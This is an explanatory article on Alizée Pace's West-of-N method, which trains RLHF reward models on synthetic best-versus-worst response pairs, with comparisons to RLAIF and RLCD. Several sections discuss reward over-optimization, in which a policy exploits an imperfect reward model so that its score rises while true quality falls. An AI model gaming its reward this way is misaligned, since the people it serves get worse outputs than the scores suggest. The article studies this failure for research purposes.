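# Alizée Pace and West-of-N: Synthetic Preferences for Training Reward Models

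## Alizée Pace's research and the problem of training reward models

Alizée Pace is a machine learning researcher who completed a doctorate at ETH Zurich in 2025. She is the first author of *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for improving reward models. A reward model scores a language model's response to a prompt, and developers usually train it on people's choices between responses. West-of-N supplements those choices with pairs that no person has judged. It samples many responses to a prompt, uses an existing preference model to pick the best and the worst, and trains the reward model on that pair as well. The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N".

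Most of Pace's other work concerns medicine. In November 2021 Pace became a doctoral student with ELLIS, a European network of AI research institutes, working at ETH Zurich and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. The doctoral project, listed in ELLIS's *Alizée Pace* as "Policy learning for clinical decision support", is about recommending treatments based on electronic health records. Pace worked on West-of-N during an internship at Google, with four co-authors from Google Research.

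Pace's thesis, *Predictions, Policies, Rewards* (February 2025), has three parts. The first is about predicting how the condition of intensive care patients will develop. The second is about learning which actions to take from recorded decisions, since nobody can try out treatments on patients to see what happens. It includes the methods POETREE and Delphic offline reinforcement learning. The third is about how to define a good outcome. A hospital might want survival, quality-adjusted life years, or fewer complications of a particular kind, and Pace proposes learning such goals from experts' comparisons instead of specifying them manually. Experts' time is expensive, so both methods in this part are designed to get more out of few comparisons. One is West-of-N, and the other, which Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) describe in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*,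 simulates courses of events and selects the ones most worth showing to an expert.

### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the model that chooses what to do, to maximize a numerical reward. When the policy is a language model, it chooses what response to write, and nobody has a formula for how good a response is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore estimates the reward from people's choices between responses. Developers normally start with a language model already fine-tuned on good example responses, then follow three steps.

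Developers first collect preference pairs. A person reads a prompt $x$ and two responses to it and picks the better one. Each record contains the prompt, the preferred response $y_+$ and the rejected one $y_-$. Developers ask for comparisons because people find them easier to give than scores. The datasets are large. One standard collection of Reddit post summaries has 64,000 pairs, and Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogue has 170,000.

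Next they fit the reward model. The data contain only choices, so turning them into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, then the probability that a person prefers $y_+$ is

$$P(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y_+))}{\exp(r(x,y_+)) + \exp(r(x,y_-))} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big),$$

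where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give even odds, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt would change nothing, so a single score has no absolute meaning.

Under this assumption, each response gets one number, so the preferences have to be transitive. If A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C, even if people's actual choices don't follow that pattern. A pairwise model, which compares two responses directly, avoids this restriction and can be more accurate. But reinforcement learning needs a score for each response on its own, so developers ultimately use a pointwise reward model.

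Training consists of adjusting the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_+,y_-)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_+) - r_\theta(x,y_-)\big)\Big].$$

For each pair in the preference data $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}$, the loss penalises the reward model more heavily the lower the probability it gives to the choice the person made. This makes the loss sensitive to wrong labels. Each pair pushes the two scores apart with a strength of $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$, where the gap is the score of the response labelled better minus the score of the other. If the reward model already puts the better response 2 points ahead, a correctly labelled pair pushes with a strength of only 0.12, because there is little left to learn, while a mislabelled pair pushes in the wrong direction with a strength of 0.88, which outweighs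 seven correct ones.

The last step is to optimize the policy. It writes responses to a set of prompts $\mathcal{D}$, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

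The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy $\pi$ generates. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model $\pi_0$, usually the fine-tuned model from which training began. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate. Under this objective, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to the reference model's probability times $\exp(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta)$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that the reward model overrates by half a point becomes about 150 times more likely relative to the others than it should be. If developers optimize a policy hard enough against an imperfect reward model, the score keeps rising while the true quality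 of the responses falls, a failure known as reward over-optimization. A higher $\beta$ limits the damage but also limits the improvement, and it doesn't make the scores more accurate.

### Why preference data is the bottleneck

Better scores require better preference data. Pace and colleagues name three things that matter: the quantity of data, the accuracy of the labels, and the choice of responses to compare. To show that quantity matters, they cite Meta's work on Llama 2, where the reward model kept improving as the developers bought more human comparisons. For each comparison, developers must pay someone to read two responses carefully. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much.

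Human labels are also noisy, because two summaries may be about equally good and tired or hurried people make mistakes. The Reddit collection records how confident each labeller was, and Lee and colleagues used only the pairs labelled with high confidence to evaluate AI labels on summaries.

It also matters which responses people compared, though this is easier to overlook. Once policy training begins, the reward model scores only what the current policy writes. Responses sampled from that policy are on-policy data. A stored human dataset mostly isn't on-policy, because its responses came from other models or from earlier versions of the same one. On the Reddit summaries, Pace and colleagues found that their policy was orders of magnitude more likely to produce its own samples than the responses in the human dataset. A reward model trained on that dataset learns to distinguish between summaries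 that the policy will seldom write, and may do poorly on the ones it does write.

On-policy data does not stay on-policy, because training changes the policy and its responses drift away from those used to train the reward model. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". For Llama 2, Meta repeatedly had human labellers judge fresh samples from the latest policy. This works, but developers pay the full cost of labelling each time.

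### Best-of-N sampling and self-training

West-of-N combines two older techniques. One is Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one that a reward model ranks highest. When N is 64, the winner scores higher, on average, than about 98.5% of the responses the policy would write for that prompt. Developers can show the winner to the user, which requires generating 64 responses for each answer, or they can fine-tune the policy on a collection of winners. Both uses were common by 2023. As far as Pace and colleagues knew, no one had previously used Best-of-N sampling to train the reward model itself.

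Best-of-N carries the same risk as reinforcement learning. A response can rank first out of 64 because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a larger pool is more likely to contain an overrated response.

Self-training dates back to work on pattern recognition in the 1960s. A developer starts with a small labelled dataset and a much larger unlabelled one. The developer trains a first model, the teacher, on the labelled data and then uses its predictions, called pseudo-labels, to label the rest. A second model, the student, trains on both sets. The method has produced clear gains in computer vision and machine translation. The student gets no new human judgements, but it trains on a much wider range of inputs. For a reward model, those extra inputs can be on-policy responses.

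The teacher model's mistakes can become the student's training data, so practitioners usually discard pseudo-labels that the teacher assigns with low confidence. West-of-N goes further by choosing, from a pool of responses, the pair that the teacher ranks with the highest confidence.

### Synthetic preferences before West-of-N

By 2023 there were two well-known ways to produce preference pairs without human labellers. The older is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model does the labelling. Anthropic researchers introduced it in 2022 as part of Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model using a written list of principles.

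Lee and colleagues prompt a general-purpose language model with instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, and then the text and two candidate responses, numbered 1 and 2. They take the label from the probabilities that the model assigns to "1" and "2" as its next word. This gives a graded label, such as 0.6 against 0.4, which carries more information than a bare choice. Language models, especially smaller ones, tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers run each pair in both orders and average the results. Having the model reason about the two responses before answering brought its labels closer to human ones on every task they tried.

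Human raters preferred the resulting RLAIF policy to the fine-tuned starting model 71% of the time on summaries and 63% of the time on helpful dialogue, compared with 73% and 64% for a policy trained on human feedback (RLHF). Neither difference was statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of RLAIF responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF. Mixing human and AI labels brought no improvement over human labels alone, though the researchers tried only one way of combining them.

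Pace and colleagues worried about the accuracy of RLAIF labels, which they class as noisy because a prompted model cannot always recognise harmful content in Anthropic's dialogues as well as people can. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, an overview from 2025, instead describes AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias" and human feedback as the reverse. The two descriptions are compatible if "noise" means any wrong label in the first case and only random error in the second. The distinction matters because random mistakes tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, whereas a model that misjudges a certain kind of harm will do so consistently, and collecting more of its labels only repeats the error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, similarly notes that RLAIF replaces the human comparison probability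 with an AI's, so any bias or overconfidence in the AI judge can distort what the policy learns. West-of-N is exposed to the same problem, since its labels also come from a teacher model.

Pace and colleagues credit RLAIF with using on-policy data, which it can do because a language model can label whatever the current policy has just written. Their own RLAIF baseline did not use this advantage. For the Reddit and Anthropic datasets, they had PaLM 2 Bison, a Google language model, label pairs of responses already in the human data, so the pairs were as off-policy as before.

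The second approach, reinforcement learning from contrast distillation (RLCD), does not need a judge to compare responses. Yang and colleagues, who proposed it in 2023, prompt a language model twice for the same query, once to encourage a good response and once to encourage a bad one. For a summary, one prompt might ask for accuracy and the other for inaccuracy. RLCD then labels the response to the positive prompt as preferred.

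Pace and colleagues object that RLCD's responses are off-policy and its labels are noisy. The responses are off-policy because a policy answering an ordinary query is not told to be inaccurate and will rarely write the kind of response that instruction produces. The mismatch was greater in their Reddit experiments, where the policy they were training could not follow the contrasting adjectives in the prompts and they had to use PaLM 2 Bison to write the responses instead. The labels are noisy because they record which prompt produced each response, and a model told to write a bad summary may still write a decent one.

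## How West-of-N chooses its preference pairs

West-of-N draws both responses in a pair from the policy, using an ordinary prompt. The labels come from a teacher model that makes mistakes, so the method depends on finding pairs the teacher is unlikely to mislabel.

### The algorithm

The procedure starts with a policy, a dataset of preference pairs and a set of prompts that nobody has labelled. It then runs as follows:

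1. Train the base preference model, the teacher, on the preference pairs.
2. For each unlabelled prompt, sample N responses from the policy.
3. Keep the two responses that the teacher can rank with the most confidence, and label them in that order.
4. Optionally, discard pairs that fail a filter.
5. Train the student reward model on the original and new pairs together.

Let $P_\theta(a \succ b \mid x)$ be the teacher's probability that response $a$ beats response $b$. Step 3 picks the pair $(y_+, y_-)$ whose probability is the highest in the pool:

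$$P_\theta(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x) = \max_{a,\,b\ \text{in the pool}} P_\theta(a \succ b \mid x).$$

With a pointwise teacher, these are simply the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses.

Suppose N is 4 and the teacher scores the responses 1.5, 0.4, 0.1 and -1.5. The two middle responses are 0.3 apart, which under the Bradley-Terry model gives a preference probability of about 0.57. Even if the teacher's scores are exactly right, a person would disagree with that label 43% of the time. The best and worst responses are 3 points apart, which gives a probability of about 0.95. Choosing one of the six possible pairs at random would give about 0.80 on average.

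Ordinary self-training corresponds to N = 2, where the teacher has to label whatever two responses are generated, even if they are close in quality. Practitioners can discard the close pairs afterwards, but then they lose those prompts. West-of-N looks for a clear pair among many responses to each prompt, so every prompt can contribute one. This requires much more generation, since 30,000 prompts with 64 responses each come to nearly two million responses.

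Pace and colleagues used N = 64 in most experiments and sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the policy favour more likely words. They trained the teacher on half of each human dataset and used only the prompts from the other half. They then trained the student on equal numbers of original and new pairs.

### The pairwise teacher and its tournament

Only the student has to be pointwise, so Pace and colleagues could use a pairwise teacher. They took the design from *SLiC-HF*, in which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained two models of the same size on the same Reddit comparisons. The pairwise model took a post with two summaries, marked A and B, and output the letter of the better one. The pointwise model took one summary and output "Good" or "Bad", and the probability of "Good" was its score. The pairwise model matched held-out human choices 73.23% of the time, and the pointwise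 model 71.34%.

A pairwise teacher produces no scores to sort by, and comparing every response with every other takes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, or 2,016 when N is 64. Pace and colleagues therefore run an elimination tournament. The first round compares 32 random pairs. Later rounds compare the 32 winners until one remains, which takes 31 comparisons. The 32 losers go through a separate bracket in which the worse response advances, which takes another 31. The total is 94, or $3N/2 - 2$ in general.

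The tournament finds the best and worst responses only approximately. If the teacher ranks A over B, B over C and C over A, the winner depends on how the responses are paired, and a single wrong comparison can eliminate the best response. Such errors often do little harm, because the label is still right as long as the final winner is better than the final loser. The teacher has usually not compared those two directly, so a developer who wants its confidence in the final pair needs a 95th comparison.

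The pairwise teacher produced better students than a pointwise one, and its labels matched GPT-4's judgments more often. On held-out Reddit pairs, the teacher was 72.5% accurate, and the student matched that accuracy despite being pointwise.

### What Theorem 4.1 guarantees

Pace and colleagues support the method with a theorem about label accuracy. Let $P^*(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x)$ be the true probability that $y_+$ is preferred to $y_-$. The theorem assumes that the teacher's probability is within $\epsilon$ of the true one for every prompt and every pair of responses. It concludes that

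$$\lim_{N\to\infty} P^*(y_{\text{best}} \succ y_{\text{worst}} \mid x) \ge 1 - 2\epsilon.$$

If the error were at most 0.05, the label would be correct at least 90% of the time once the pool is large enough.

The proof is short. As N grows, the pool comes to include every response the policy can write, so the teacher is at least as confident in the selected pair as in any other pair $(y_+, y_-)$. The error assumption then applies twice, once to the selected pair and once to the other pair:

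$$\begin{aligned}
P^*(y_{\text{best}} \succ y_{\text{worst}}) &\ge P_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \succ y_{\text{worst}}) - \epsilon \\
&\ge P_\theta(y_+ \succ y_-) - \epsilon \\
&\ge P^*(y_+ \succ y_-) - 2\epsilon.
\end{aligned}$$

This holds for every pair, including the one with the highest true preference probability. The last step sets that probability to 1, which gives $1 - 2\epsilon$.

The theorem also relies on an unlisted assumption that, for every prompt, the policy can write two responses so different in quality that people would essentially never disagree about which is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no finite gap in scores gives a preference probability of exactly 1. If the highest probability the policy can reach is $s$, the proof guarantees only $s - 2\epsilon$. With $s = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the guarantee falls from 0.9 to 0.8. A policy that writes similar summaries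 every time will have a low $s$, and drawing more samples will not raise it.

The theorem becomes useless if we try to fix the last step by assuming that $P^*$ is always 0 or 1, which makes $s$ equal to 1. If the teacher's error is then below 0.5 on every pair, it never puts the wrong response first, so there are no mistakes to avoid. If the teacher does make mistakes, $\epsilon$ is at least 0.5 and the guaranteed probability is zero or less.

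Pace and colleagues count a label in the original preference data as correct if $P^*$ is above 0.5, meaning that most people would agree with it. Under the weaker bound, selected pairs still meet that standard in the limit whenever $s - 2\epsilon$ exceeds 0.5. The first line of the proof is more useful in practice because it holds for any N and needs no assumption about $s$. If the teacher gives a pair a probability of 0.95 and its error is at most 0.05, the true probability is at least 0.90.

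The first version of the paper, from January 2024, stated the result without the limit. Its proof took the maximum over all possible responses, although the algorithm takes it over a pool of N. Without the limit, the theorem is false for small pools, because with N = 2 the policy may write two equally good summaries. The October 2024 revision added the limit, but this doesn't establish how close a pool of 64 comes to the bound.

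The assumption of a uniform error is harder to defend. A teacher is trained on few very good or very bad responses, so its error is likely to be largest on these, which are the ones West-of-N selects. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses Best-of-N sampling under a more realistic assumption, a bound on the reward model's average squared error over the policy's responses. A larger pool is more likely to contain a good response, but under this assumption the potential loss from picking an overrated one grows with $\sqrt{N\epsilon^2}$, where $\epsilon^2$ is now the average squared error. At N = 64 that is eight times the typical error, ignoring constants, and Huang and colleagues construct cases in which Best-of-N loses that much.

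Their result concerns the quality of the winning response. West-of-N requires only that the winner be better than the loser, so an error by the teacher makes the label wrong only if it is large enough to reverse the true order. Still, if the teacher badly overrates one mediocre summary and badly underrates another, the two can form a pair, which the teacher will label with high confidence.

### Testing the choice of pair

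Pace and colleagues used the Reddit summaries to compare West-of-N with two simpler ways of choosing pairs. All the reward models started from the same half of the human data.

| Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy on confident labels | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the human data | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| + ordinary self-training (N = 2) | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| + best against random | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
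| + best against worst (West-of-N) | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

The first two columns of results measure agreement with held-out human choices, and the second includes only choices the labellers made confidently. For the last column, each reward model scored 64 summaries, and a separate preference model compared the highest-scoring one with a single summary from the policy.

Ordinary self-training made the reward model slightly worse, while West-of-N improved it on every measure. Both methods copy labels from a stronger pairwise teacher, so copying alone can't explain West-of-N's gain.

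Pace and colleagues attribute the difference to label quality, but the best-against-random result doesn't fully fit that explanation. The best of 64 responses should beat a random one more reliably than one random response beats another, so these labels should be cleaner than those from ordinary self-training. But accuracy was lower, at 69.5% against 70.2%, while the win rate was higher. This may be because the student trains on excellent summaries but rarely on terrible ones, which would help it pick a winner from 64 without helping it judge the more ordinary pairs in the human data. However, the accuracy gap is only 0.7 points, and the researchers give no error bars for these results.

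In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) give further evidence that the choice of pair matters even when every label is right. They assume a judge that always identifies the best and worst responses correctly. They trained reward models on responses to prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, and treated a strong reward model's rankings as correct. Models trained on best-against-worst pairs were more accurate than those trained on best-against-random pairs when there were few training pairs, and about as accurate when there were many.

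### How many responses to sample

At N = 2, the new pairs made the reward model worse. As N increased, the model soon outperformed the original and kept improving up to N = 64, the largest value that Pace and colleagues tested. They also had GPT-4 check the labels. It agreed with them more often as N increased, and eventually more often than it agreed with labels that people had given confidently. This is good evidence that selection makes the labels cleaner, although it relies on GPT-4's judgement of which labels are correct.

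Early increases in N matter most. Suppose the teacher's scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average gap between the highest and lowest scores is then about 1.1 at N = 2, 2.1 at N = 4 and 4.7 at N = 64. Doubling N from 64 to 128 adds only about 0.5.

Pace and colleagues also found that the selected responses became less likely under the policy as the pool size, N, grew, although at N = 64 they were still far more likely than the responses in the human dataset. In the first version of the paper, they added that the best responses were consistently more likely than the worst ones, which they took as a sign that the fine-tuned policy was already partly aligned with people's preferences.

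Pukdee and colleagues identify a different drawback of a large N. In their analysis, increasing N widens the gap in reward between the two responses in a pair, which makes their order easier to learn. But it also concentrates the data on comparisons between extremes, so the student gets little information about responses in the middle of the reward range. In an experiment with artificial data, where the rejected response was an independent random draw, N = 2 matched or beat larger pools once there were at least 8,192 pairs. With 131,072 pairs, it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On UltraFeedback, small pools caught up with large ones but did not overtake them.

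They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are easy to get. For West-of-N, whose labels are easy to get, this advice seems to favour small pools and more prompts, but it assumes a judge that never makes a mistake. With a fallible teacher, a larger pool also makes the labels more accurate. Pace and colleagues found that N = 2 did harm, which suggests that this second benefit is too large to ignore.

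### Reward over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimization by letting a large reward model stand in for people. It labelled the training data for smaller reward models, and then judged the responses that those models selected. With Best-of-N sampling, the true score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \tfrac{N-1}{N}},$$

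which rises to a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then declines. The quantity under the square root is the KL divergence between the Best-of-N responses and the policy's ordinary ones. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model, and more training data generally gave higher true scores and less over-optimization. The researchers chose the curve using pools of up to 1,000 responses, then found that it also predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000.

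Random error alone need not cause such a decline. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting high-scoring responses also favors those with positive noise, but their expected true quality still rises. If quality and noise vary equally, half of any gap in scores reflects a difference in true quality, on average. West-of-N labels would then keep getting more reliable as the pool grew. Gao and colleagues observed a decline, so their reward models must also have made a different kind of error, such as very large errors on unusual responses.

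West-of-N picks the responses the teacher scores highest and lowest, which can select for the teacher's errors at both ends of the ranking. Pace and colleagues therefore expected that label quality, and with it the student's performance, might decline once N was large enough. They saw no decline up to N = 64. They link the risk to Theorem 4.1, but the theorem can't predict a decline, because its guarantee does not weaken as the pool grows if $\epsilon$ is fixed. The labels can get much worse only if the teacher's error is much larger on extreme responses, which a small uniform error rules out.

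A pool of 64 is also modest by the standards of this research. It corresponds to a divergence of about 3.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), compared with about 10 for a pool of 60,000. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, estimate how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They find that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

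$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the divergence from the original policy. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, further optimization brings no more benefit and risks doing harm. The rule fitted their experiments closely, including those with Best-of-N sampling, for reward models trained on up to 300,000 comparisons.

Half of the Reddit data is about 32,000 pairs, for which $\log M$ is 10.4, well above 3.2. This is consistent with the absence of over-optimization at N = 64, but the check is rough. The theory includes a further factor for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, which nobody has measured for the Reddit data. Aouad and colleagues also trained on responses from the policy they were optimizing, whereas the Reddit comparisons are mostly off-policy and probably support less optimization than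 the same number of on-policy comparisons would. Because the limit grows with $\log M$, collecting ten times as many comparisons raises it by only 2.3 nats.

Some evidence from a different setting suggests that larger pools can cause problems. When Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained policies directly on best-worst pairs in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, performance stopped improving or declined as the pool grew from 5 to 200 responses.

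### Filtering the selected pairs

Even the clearest pair for a prompt may not be very clear, so Pace and colleagues tested two filters. Each filter scores every selected pair and discards those below a cutoff, which the researchers chose based on performance on validation data.

One filter uses the teacher's confidence, $P_\theta(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x)$. It removes prompts whose responses were all about equally good, and it improved accuracy on human data and the quality of the summaries that the reward model picked from a pool. In 2020, by contrast, OpenAI researchers found that filtering human labels by confidence made a reward model worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that the earlier filter left too little data, which matters less when a model can generate more. They also suggest that a person's judgement of a close pair is still informative, whereas the teacher's may be little better than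 a guess.

The other filter removes pairs that the policy is unlikely to generate, as measured by the summed log-likelihood of the two responses, $\log\pi(y_+ \mid x) + \log\pi(y_- \mid x)$. Discarding some of the least likely pairs improved accuracy on the human data less than the confidence filter did, but it made the reward model better at picking good summaries from the policy's own samples. The sum is not adjusted for length, and longer responses usually have lower likelihoods, so this filter probably also favours shorter responses.

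Neither filter reliably catches a pair that the teacher ranks wrongly with high confidence. A badly overrated summary passes the confidence filter, and the policy may also be likely to write it. In the first version of the paper, Pace and colleagues suggested training an ensemble of reward models and keeping only pairs with low uncertainty across the ensemble. Models trained separately on the same data tend to make different predictions where the data doesn't determine the answer, so comparing them could expose some confident mistakes, but not a bias that they all learned from the same human labels. The researchers left the idea for further work because they had seen no over-optimization at N = 64, and the October 2024 revision omits it.

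## What West-of-N achieved and what later research found

Pace and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogues, which they split into a helpful set and a harmless set. The policy and reward models were versions of T5-XXL, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. The October 2024 revision adds a test on UltraFeedback with Gemma 2B, a newer and smaller Google model. These models are small and old by today's standards, so the scores show how the methods compared in 2024 but are weak evidence of what reward models can do now.

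West-of-N used the labels from only half of each dataset. The researchers also trained a reward model on all the human data to measure how much the other half's labels helped.

As in the tests of pair selection, they measured each reward model's accuracy on human choices and its best-of-64 win rate. On the Reddit data they also trained policies against the reward models with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 and a model called the "Autorater" judged the resulting responses against a single response from the original fine-tuned policy. The Autorater was a smaller T5 model trained on the held-out human choices, which none of the reward models had seen. No people rated the responses, and the Autorater is a rough substitute. On human comparisons outside its training data, it agreed with people 71.3% of the time for Reddit, 64.5% for the helpful set and 70.0% for the harmless set.

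The table gives accuracy and GPT-4 win rates, all in percent.

| Training data | Reddit accuracy | Reddit best of 64 | Reddit after RL | Helpful accuracy | Helpful best of 64 | Harmless accuracy | Harmless best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the human data | 70.9 | 72.8 | 69.2 | 65.5 | 77.5 | 70.2 | 72.3 |
| Half + RLAIF | 71.1 | 74.3 | 68.8 | 66.1 | 80.5 | 69.9 | 67.2 |
| Half + RLCD | 68.8 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 65.6 | 77.1 | 72.1 | 73.3 |
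| Half + West-of-N | 72.5 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 80.9 | 72.3 | 81.8 |
| All of the human data | 71.6 | 73.7 | 70.6 | 66.1 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 82.7 |

West-of-N improved on the half-data reward model in every column, but many of the gains are small. Each win rate is an average over about 1,000 prompts, so two equally good reward models could easily differ by 3 or 4 points by chance. The 9.5-point gain on the harmless set is well beyond that range, but the gains of about 2 points on Reddit are within it. The Autorater measured a larger gain on Reddit, from 85.2% to 90.4% for the best of 64, though the baseline is uncertain because the paper lists 86.1% elsewhere for what appears to be the same model.

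West-of-N also beat RLAIF and RLCD in every column, though its win rates were much higher only on the harmless set. On that set, adding RLAIF labels made the reward model worse, which fits the researchers' concern that a prompted model can fail to recognise harmful content. On the helpful set, RLAIF's win rate was 3 points above the half-data model's when judged by GPT-4, but nearly 5 points below it when judged by the Autorater. Pace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may be biased towards reward models trained on AI labels, although they used a different model, PaLM 2, to produce those labels.

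### Comparison with more human data

Pace and colleagues claim that West-of-N helps at least as much as adding a similar amount of human data. The accuracy figures support this. West-of-N was 0.9 points ahead of the full human dataset on Reddit and 0.6 points ahead on the helpful set, and the two tied on the harmless set.

The win rates suggest that West-of-N helps as much as human data rather than more. After reinforcement learning on Reddit, the win rate judged by GPT-4 was 70.9% with West-of-N and 70.6% with the full human dataset. On both Anthropic sets, the full human data did better, by 0.7 and 0.9 points. All three gaps are within chance.

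Reddit is a weak test of the claim because doubling the human data there raised the win rate after reinforcement learning by only 1.4 points, which left West-of-N little to match. The researchers suggest that the extra labels helped little because they compared summaries the policy would seldom write. The best evidence that pairs without human labels can replace human ones comes from the harmless set, where the extra human labels added 10.4 points and West-of-N added 9.5.

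The revised paper adds a more direct test, in which GPT-4 compared the trained Reddit policies with each other. This can reveal differences that disappear when both policies are compared with the same weak baseline. GPT-4 judged each pair of outputs in both orders, and the researchers counted a draw if its preference changed with the order. Pace and colleagues report that the West-of-N policy did better than the one trained on all the human data. This supports the stronger claim, but the result comes from one judge, one dataset and a single policy for each method.

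### How much of the gain is distillation

Some of West-of-N's gain over human data could also come from distillation, because its pointwise reward model learned from the judgments of a more accurate pairwise model. The reward model trained on all the human data was also pointwise but had no such teacher.

The student matched its teacher's accuracy on Reddit and came within 0.2 points of the teacher's 66.9% on the helpful set. In both cases, its accuracy rose from the level of a pointwise model to roughly that of its teacher, as distillation would produce. On the harmless set, it beat the teacher's 71.4% by 0.9 points, which is harder to explain by distillation unless the difference is noise.

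The failure of ordinary self-training showed that copying a teacher's labels is not enough and that the pairs have to be clear. It is still unknown whether the pairs also had to come from the policy. The researchers could have tested this by having the pairwise teacher relabel the second half of the human pairs, keeping only its most confident labels, and training a pointwise student on those. They could also have given the full-data reward model a pairwise teacher of its own. They report neither experiment, so their results don't separate the value of a better teacher from that of on-policy responses.

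### Weak starting data

West-of-N can start from any preference data, so Pace and colleagues also tried it on Reddit without human preference labels. Accuracy rose from 60.3% to 61.1% when they started from RLCD pairs alone, and from 68.6% to 69.9% when they started from RLAIF labels. Both gains are smaller than the 1.6 points with human data, as one would expect if a worse teacher mislabels more pairs. Win rates judged by GPT-4 fit this explanation less well, rising by 2.1 points with RLCD, 0.3 with RLAIF and 2.2 with human labels.

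The combination of RLAIF and West-of-N matters most in practice because it trains a reward model without people having to compare summaries. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model's best-of-64 win rate was 74.8%, against 72.8% for a reward model trained on half of the human labels. The Autorater scored the two almost equally, but the fully synthetic model was one percentage point less accurate at predicting human choices.

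The preferences in UltraFeedback also come from a model. GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt, and the researchers paired the highest-rated response with one of the other three, chosen at random. West-of-N improved the reward model on this dataset too, so the method does not depend on T5 or on human labels.

Because a student model depends on its teacher's data, Pace and colleagues propose in their impact statement that developers use some of the money saved on labelling to check the initial preferences and the finished reward model more closely.

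### A second round

Pace and colleagues also tested whether a second round of West-of-N could keep the reward model up to date as the policy changes, which Meta had done with new human labels. They sampled new responses from the policy after reinforcement learning, used the first-round reward model to select the best and worst, and trained another reward model on equal numbers of human-labeled pairs and new synthetic pairs.

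On Reddit, a second round of West-of-N lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 71.5%, still slightly above the 70.9% without West-of-N. But the best-of-64 win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 75.0% to 80.8%, a larger gain than in the first round. The researchers think the reward model became better at judging strong responses from the policy and worse at judging the off-policy summaries in the human test set. If so, accuracy on a stored dataset is a poor guide to how useful a reward model will be in training.

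The Autorater measured a much smaller improvement, from 90.4% to 91.2%. It was trained on the human comparisons, so it may miss differences between summaries that are better than any in that dataset. Or the second round may have favoured some feature that GPT-4 rates highly but people don't care about. Human raters could have settled this. The researchers also stopped after two rounds and report no policy trained against the second-round reward model, so it is unclear whether errors build up when each student model becomes the next teacher.

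### Best-worst pairs for training policies directly

Other groups were using the same kind of pair for a different purpose. Pace and colleagues cite *Self-Rewarding Language Models* and *SimPO*, both from 2024, as concurrent work that used best-worst pairs to train policies by direct preference optimization (DPO) or a variant of it. DPO skips the separate reward model and minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

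This is the usual reward-model loss, except that the score of a response is now $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy $\pi$ and its probability under the reference model $\pi_0$. Training therefore raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

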